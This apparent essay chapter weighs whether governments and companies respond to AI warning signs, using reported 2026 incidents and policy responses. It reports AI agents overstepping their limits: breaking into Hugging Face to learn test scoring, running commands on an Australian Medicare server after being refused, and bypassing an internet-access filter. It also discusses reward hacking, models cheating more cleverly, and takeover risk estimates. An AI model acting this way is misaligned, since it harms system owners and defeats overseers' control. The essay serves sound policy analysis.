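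Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases under a law with clear and fair procedures. Such a law could require officials to give their technical reasons within a few days of an emergency order and let an independent court or agency review them. An independent body could also hear complaints from defenders whom a company had turned away. Neither reform would slow decisions much, because the emergency order could still take effect at once. But both would have to be in place before the next dangerous model appears, because the Commerce Department took three days to suspend this one and Congress would need far longer to write the rules.

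## Whether elites respond to warning signs

Congress will write such rules in time only if its members treat the first dangerous models as a warning. In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked whether the world's elites would handle the arrival of human-level AI well without special efforts by the few people already worried about it. He gave a rough argument that they would, crediting its structure to the researcher Carl Shulman. He did not find the argument very comforting, and enough has happened since then to test it.

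### The argument for hope

The argument is that visible signals will appear before powerful AI does, that elites who see them will take safety measures, and that those measures will be enough.

AI seemed likely to give visible signals because it had mostly improved smoothly. New ideas usually needed years of small adjustments, and scores in vision, speech and games rose along fairly steady curves. Researchers could also track AI's growing ability to improve itself, and others would notice as it matched humans on one test after another.

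Muehlhauser cited the measures taken against asteroids and the large sums spent on limiting climate change as evidence that elites act on a danger they can see. Selfishness might motivate them more to act on AI than on the climate. A politician who ignores climate change mostly harms other people, many of them not yet born, but an AI that escaped control would threaten him and his supporters.

Muehlhauser offered less support for the claim that the measures would be enough. Leaders could find good advisers by looking for obvious marks of expertise, such as Nobel prizes. Early AI systems might help make later ones safe, and states might find a way out of an arms race.

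He had doubts about every step. He saw a more than 10 percent chance that AI would arrive without visible signals. He thought elites often fail to act despite plenty of warning, and his examples included the 2008 financial crisis and the Iraq War. He also expected their safety measures to fall short. He cited climate change on both sides of his argument, since governments have spent a great deal on it without solving it.

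The argument is fragile because it needs all three steps to hold. If each step is 80 percent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all three hold is only 51 percent.

### Gradual lessons or a last-minute scramble

Muehlhauser then published *Elites and AI*, a collection of opinions that he and two interns happened to find. He warned that the opinions did not represent any particular group and were weak evidence about what would happen. The most useful contrast is between Paul Christiano, whose test of takeoff speed appeared earlier, and the cryptographer Wei Dai.

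In Christiano's main scenario, which was optimistic, it would become fairly clear, perhaps years ahead, that AI was about to match people across most kinds of work. Researchers would move to more relevant problems, and governments would pay more attention to safety. Before facing a hard problem in controlling AI, developers would have faced a slightly easier one with slightly smaller consequences. They would also have a commercial reason to solve such problems, because customers have little use for a system its makers can't control.

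Dai also imagined steady progress, and even apparent success at controlling AI, but he still expected some AI to cross a threshold of intelligence and escape. He thought mainstream elites might scramble at the last minute to slow AI down and research better controls, but probably too late to make a difference. Both men therefore expected warning signs, but they disagreed about whether solving one control problem prepares people for the next, and about how long elites would wait before taking the subject seriously.

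Several of the other opinions concern incentives. Anna Salamon, a researcher at Muehlhauser's institute, argued that nobody would profit if AI killed everyone, whereas somebody would have profited if Germany had conquered the world with an atomic bomb. The economist James Miller thought the incentives encouraged risk-taking. The American and Chinese armies might both prefer to go slowly, yet each might hurry for fear that the other would. Miller compared private investors to gamblers who learn that the world will end if their horse loses. They may as well bet everything, because their money would be worthless after a loss. Another economist, Robin Hanson, called Miller's assumptions extreme but didn't explain why.

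Jonah Sinick, a former charity researcher, was more hopeful. He noted that states had used only two nuclear weapons, despite owning more than 10,000, and he expected people to check new risks more carefully than the Manhattan Project had checked whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, took hope from the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons. He said officials realised that such weapons took enormous effort to create but were then easy for others to copy. The same is true of a trained AI model, so the decision is a better precedent for a slowdown than the atomic bomb.

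### The signals of 2026 and who could see them

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer security tasks attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, apparently to learn how the test was scored. *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Wiblin, 2026) reports Christiano's view that the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. However, the agents did not treat people as obstacles or try to seize control of everything.

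About three weeks earlier, an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website. The agent was researching medical spending and tried to get data from a statistics portal run by Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The portal rejected some of its requests, so the agent found a way to run commands on the server without a password. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

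The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* also reports him saying that the agent's visits to three other government sites looked entirely normal. But according to Information Age's later timeline, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one of those three, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, before it turned to Medicare.

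Other developers had similar failures. Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems during a security test in May, according to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian-language report. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) describes breaches dating back to April in badly configured tests.

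The prediction that warning signs would be visible has therefore held up well. AI agents broke into real computers and did little lasting harm, which is the kind of small early failure that Christiano's scenario depends on. But some of these signs stayed hidden from almost everyone outside the companies for weeks or months. OpenAI found the Australian intrusion only because the attack on Hugging Face led it to review billions of earlier training and test runs. If the company had noticed the intrusion in June, it would have known three weeks before the Hugging Face attack that its agents might break into a computer to get an answer.

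Some of the evidence on the pace of progress is also private. In a November lecture in Toronto, Christiano complained that companies hold the most important information. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he said that three METR researchers spent weeks at Anthropic reviewing its data and reached a conclusion about acceleration similar to his own, but could not publish their results.

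Employees can raise the alarm without publishing such data, but outsiders then have to take their word for it. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, writing that it and OpenAI, his earlier employer, were "gambling with our lives". Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns* reports that his post attracted more than 125 million views. By then, any politician who followed the news would have known that some insiders were frightened, but would have found it much harder to learn whether they were right.

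### Pauses and a call to slow down

AI companies acted fastest. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares its latest models for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside cyber tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

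On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training bypassed a filter on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped that training run. Within five days it also announced a pause in other work that let its most capable models use software tools, as Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government sites over the summer.

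A two-week pause is a real sacrifice in an industry where the leading model has typically held its lead for about seven weeks. But it is weak protection, because the company that wants to restart decides when its own safeguards are good enough.

Dario Amodei proposed a broader plan on 12 September in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that new models need more time for proper evaluation. Under his plan, outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, the industry would coordinate its pace, and governments would cooperate internationally. Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him (Riley, 2026, *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar*).

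Anthropic committed to letting the evaluators in without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. A company loses little ground to its rivals by letting evaluators in, but more by slowing down alone. Miller's argument about rival armies predicts this result.

### A voluntary accord and a task force

On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses his preferred term for AI. The companies promised internal controls, independent audits and board supervision. The Accord is voluntary, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Washington was considering giving it legal force. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that, at the signing, the Vice President praised the administration's preference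 for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

Five days later Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the task force will consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, among others. It has 120 days, until around the beginning of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. The report will also cover how the government handles disclosures of security breaches. Recommendations are to follow on how agencies could respond better with their existing powers.

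Since October the American government has mostly added detail. On 5 November the Justice Department announced a task force of its own to coordinate investigations and lawsuits that involve AI. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the task force's main targets as foreign states, criminal organisations, and people or companies that use AI unlawfully. The task force might investigate a company whose AI agent broke into a computer without being told to, but its founding memorandum is mainly about people who misuse AI.

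CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates that officials and the Accord's signatories agreed to on 3 December. By the end of December each company is to have an internal safety team and an external auditor, and to announce how it will stop its models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards are to be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have independent board committees meet by then.

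Australia has gone further in one respect. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese ordered an urgent review, complained to Altman personally, and plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. The American government may face more pressure after November's elections. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the new Democratic majorities will investigate what AI companies have been doing.

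Elites did respond to the signals, so the second step of the argument is at least partly right. But Muehlhauser's phrase "safety measures" could mean anything from hiring an auditor to halting development. So far, governments have adopted measures that let companies set the pace of development, and the United States and China have agreed only to talk and to warn each other of incidents.

### Where the time went

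The table breaks down four responses by the time needed to notice a problem, decide what to do and carry out the decision. The Accord's timeline starts on 11 July, when the attack on Hugging Face began, although other events also influenced the Accord.

| Response | To notice | To decide | To act |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI tells Australia about the intrusion of 18 June | 55 days | 29 days | Same day |
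| Australia sets up a taskforce after OpenAI's email of 10 September | 9 days | 5 days | Same day |
| White House Accord | 5 days | 75 days | 124 days |
| EU rules for general-purpose AI | Before April 2021 | 39 months | 24 months |

OpenAI had documented the Australian intrusion by 12 August but did not tell the government until 10 September. That was 84 days after the date Albanese gave for the intrusion, or 83 days in Australian time, since it happened there early on 19 June. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post that draws on newspaper reports, OpenAI said it wanted to finish its investigation and send a detailed account, and later acknowledged that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

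The warning then moved slowly through the Australian government. OpenAI sent it to a public inbox for security tips, which the responsible agency, Services Australia, checked once a day. Staff read it almost 36 hours after it arrived. According to Albanese, cited in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*, the agency told the country's cyber security centre on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about it only nine days after the email, and Services Australia first asked OpenAI for more details on 22 September.

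A law requiring companies to report an intrusion within three days of discovering it would have shortened the delay by 26 days. It would not have shortened the 55 days before OpenAI noticed the intrusion. Reducing that part of the delay requires developers to monitor their agents in real time, instead of searching the records two months later.

In the other two cases, deciding and acting took most of the time. The Accord was signed 80 days after the attack, and its minimum standards are due 124 days after the signing. If the companies meet that deadline, the response will have taken 204 days, or almost seven months, and will consist of standards they wrote for themselves. The response would be about ten weeks shorter than the nine-month takeoff in the first section's example.

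The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The proposal contained no specific rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, so legislators added some during the negotiations. The Act entered into force in August 2024. Its rules for general-purpose models began to apply a year later, and the Commission could enforce them from August 2026. The whole process took more than five years, longer than the slow takeoff in the same example.

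Part of that delay was deliberate, because companies needed time to prepare. The EU has since given them more time by postponing the duties for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Still, the Act has one advantage over the Accord, because a company cannot withdraw from it.

All of these responses were slower than the suspension of Fable 5, which took three days, and OpenAI's September pause, which took at most five. The Commerce Department and OpenAI could act without anyone's permission. The slow cases all involved either creating a new rule or passing information between organisations that had no arrangement for sharing it.

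### The case for restraint

Officials who have seen the warning signs may still have reasons not to slow AI down. Clayton told *The Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high". Supporters of an American AGI project make the same argument. The United States leads China by perhaps half a year, so it could fall behind if it paused alone for long.

This is a good argument against slowing down alone. It is weaker against Amodei's proposal, which included international cooperation because one country can't safely slow down by itself. Clayton also rejected a coordinated slowdown, saying, "I don’t think any American should think that that’s a good strategy".

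Another worry is overregulation. Under its charter, the Super Intelligence Force must plan for threats from AI while also preventing "overregulation and regulatory capture". Capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford auditors and safety committees whose cost might ruin a small competitor, so the largest developers could welcome strict rules because they reduce competition. Rules written in a hurry may also fit the last incident better than the next one. The EU's decision to postpone some of its duties suggests that its original timetable was too ambitious. Voluntary promises can be made quickly, as the Accord was.

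Some leaders doubt that the danger is serious. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech report on the December meeting, Trump does not share the fear that AI could escape human control, and he maintains that nobody can hold back its development. The known incidents give him some support, since the agents were trying to get test scores and health statistics and the damage was small. Infobae relays a comment by the technology site Gizmodo that urgency helps some AI safety organisations raise money, although Gizmodo thought it would be cynical to consider nothing else.

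Even alarmed experts mostly think that a catastrophe is unlikely in any one year. A government that took drastic measures every time it faced a 4 percent risk would usually seem afterwards to have overreacted. But no regulator would license a nuclear power station with a 4 percent annual chance of a disaster, and permanently losing control of AI would be far worse. Doubt about the danger is a reason to choose measures that have few downsides if the danger turns out to be small. Sceptics also need the evidence that companies hold, so doubt does not justify leaving it inside the companies.

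### Why Christiano changed his mind

Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes Christiano as a longstanding believer that AI would take off fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. On 9 September he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its Safety and Security Committee. Christiano (2026) explained in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that he now saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He put the risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three, and stressed that these numbers expressed his own beliefs and did not come from a model.

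Christiano worried that companies might fully automate AI research within several months to several years, and that progress could then become extremely fast. Within six months of full automation, algorithms could improve more than they had in the almost ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He also worried that developers train agents to get as much reward as they can. Researchers had long suspected that this could lead agents to undermine human control and hide what they had done, and Christiano thought the recent incidents had made the suspicion more than theoretical.

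By his November lectures he was more alarmed. He told the audience that there was a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years and some risk within six to 12 months. He had raised his estimate of the chance that AI progress would keep accelerating from about 50 percent in September to around two-thirds, though he had little confidence in the data.

One reason he gave, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), was that AI had produced more advances in mathematics in October than the field had seen in the previous decade. He asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way, though he conceded that it is messier and depends more on computing power. He also cited a test of freelance jobs that take people about ten hours. In a year, the share of these jobs that AI systems completed acceptably rose from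 under 2 percent to around 40 percent.

His change of view matters for the last step of Muehlhauser's argument, that the safety measures will be enough. Christiano's old scenario relied on developers practicing on easier problems. Those problems did arrive: models cheated on tests, and developers tried to train them to stop. But in his lectures he reported that models sometimes respond by cheating more cleverly, and that nobody can yet rely on any of the proposed fixes. Developers have practiced without learning to solve the problem, which is closer to what Dai expected.

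Christiano does not share Dai's pessimism about elites. He joined OpenAI's board because he believes the company could reduce the risk significantly, and he wants companies to share evidence, agree on safety standards and slow down where necessary. In the lectures he argued that development should probably slow down now, until there is enough security and oversight to slow it more sharply later. In his September figures, 11 of the 15 percentage points of risk fall in the second and third years, so there would still be time for this to help.

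The measures under way would help most if the danger grew slowly. Auditors and board committees can find problems, which companies may then fix. These measures would help much less in the six-month acceleration that Christiano fears, which would be over before a response as slow as the Accord's had produced its first minimum standards. The Accord also depends on each company's willingness to act on what its auditors find. Clayton's report could recommend something stronger, but its recommendations are to rely on powers that agencies already have, and Clayton has already ruled out a slowdown.
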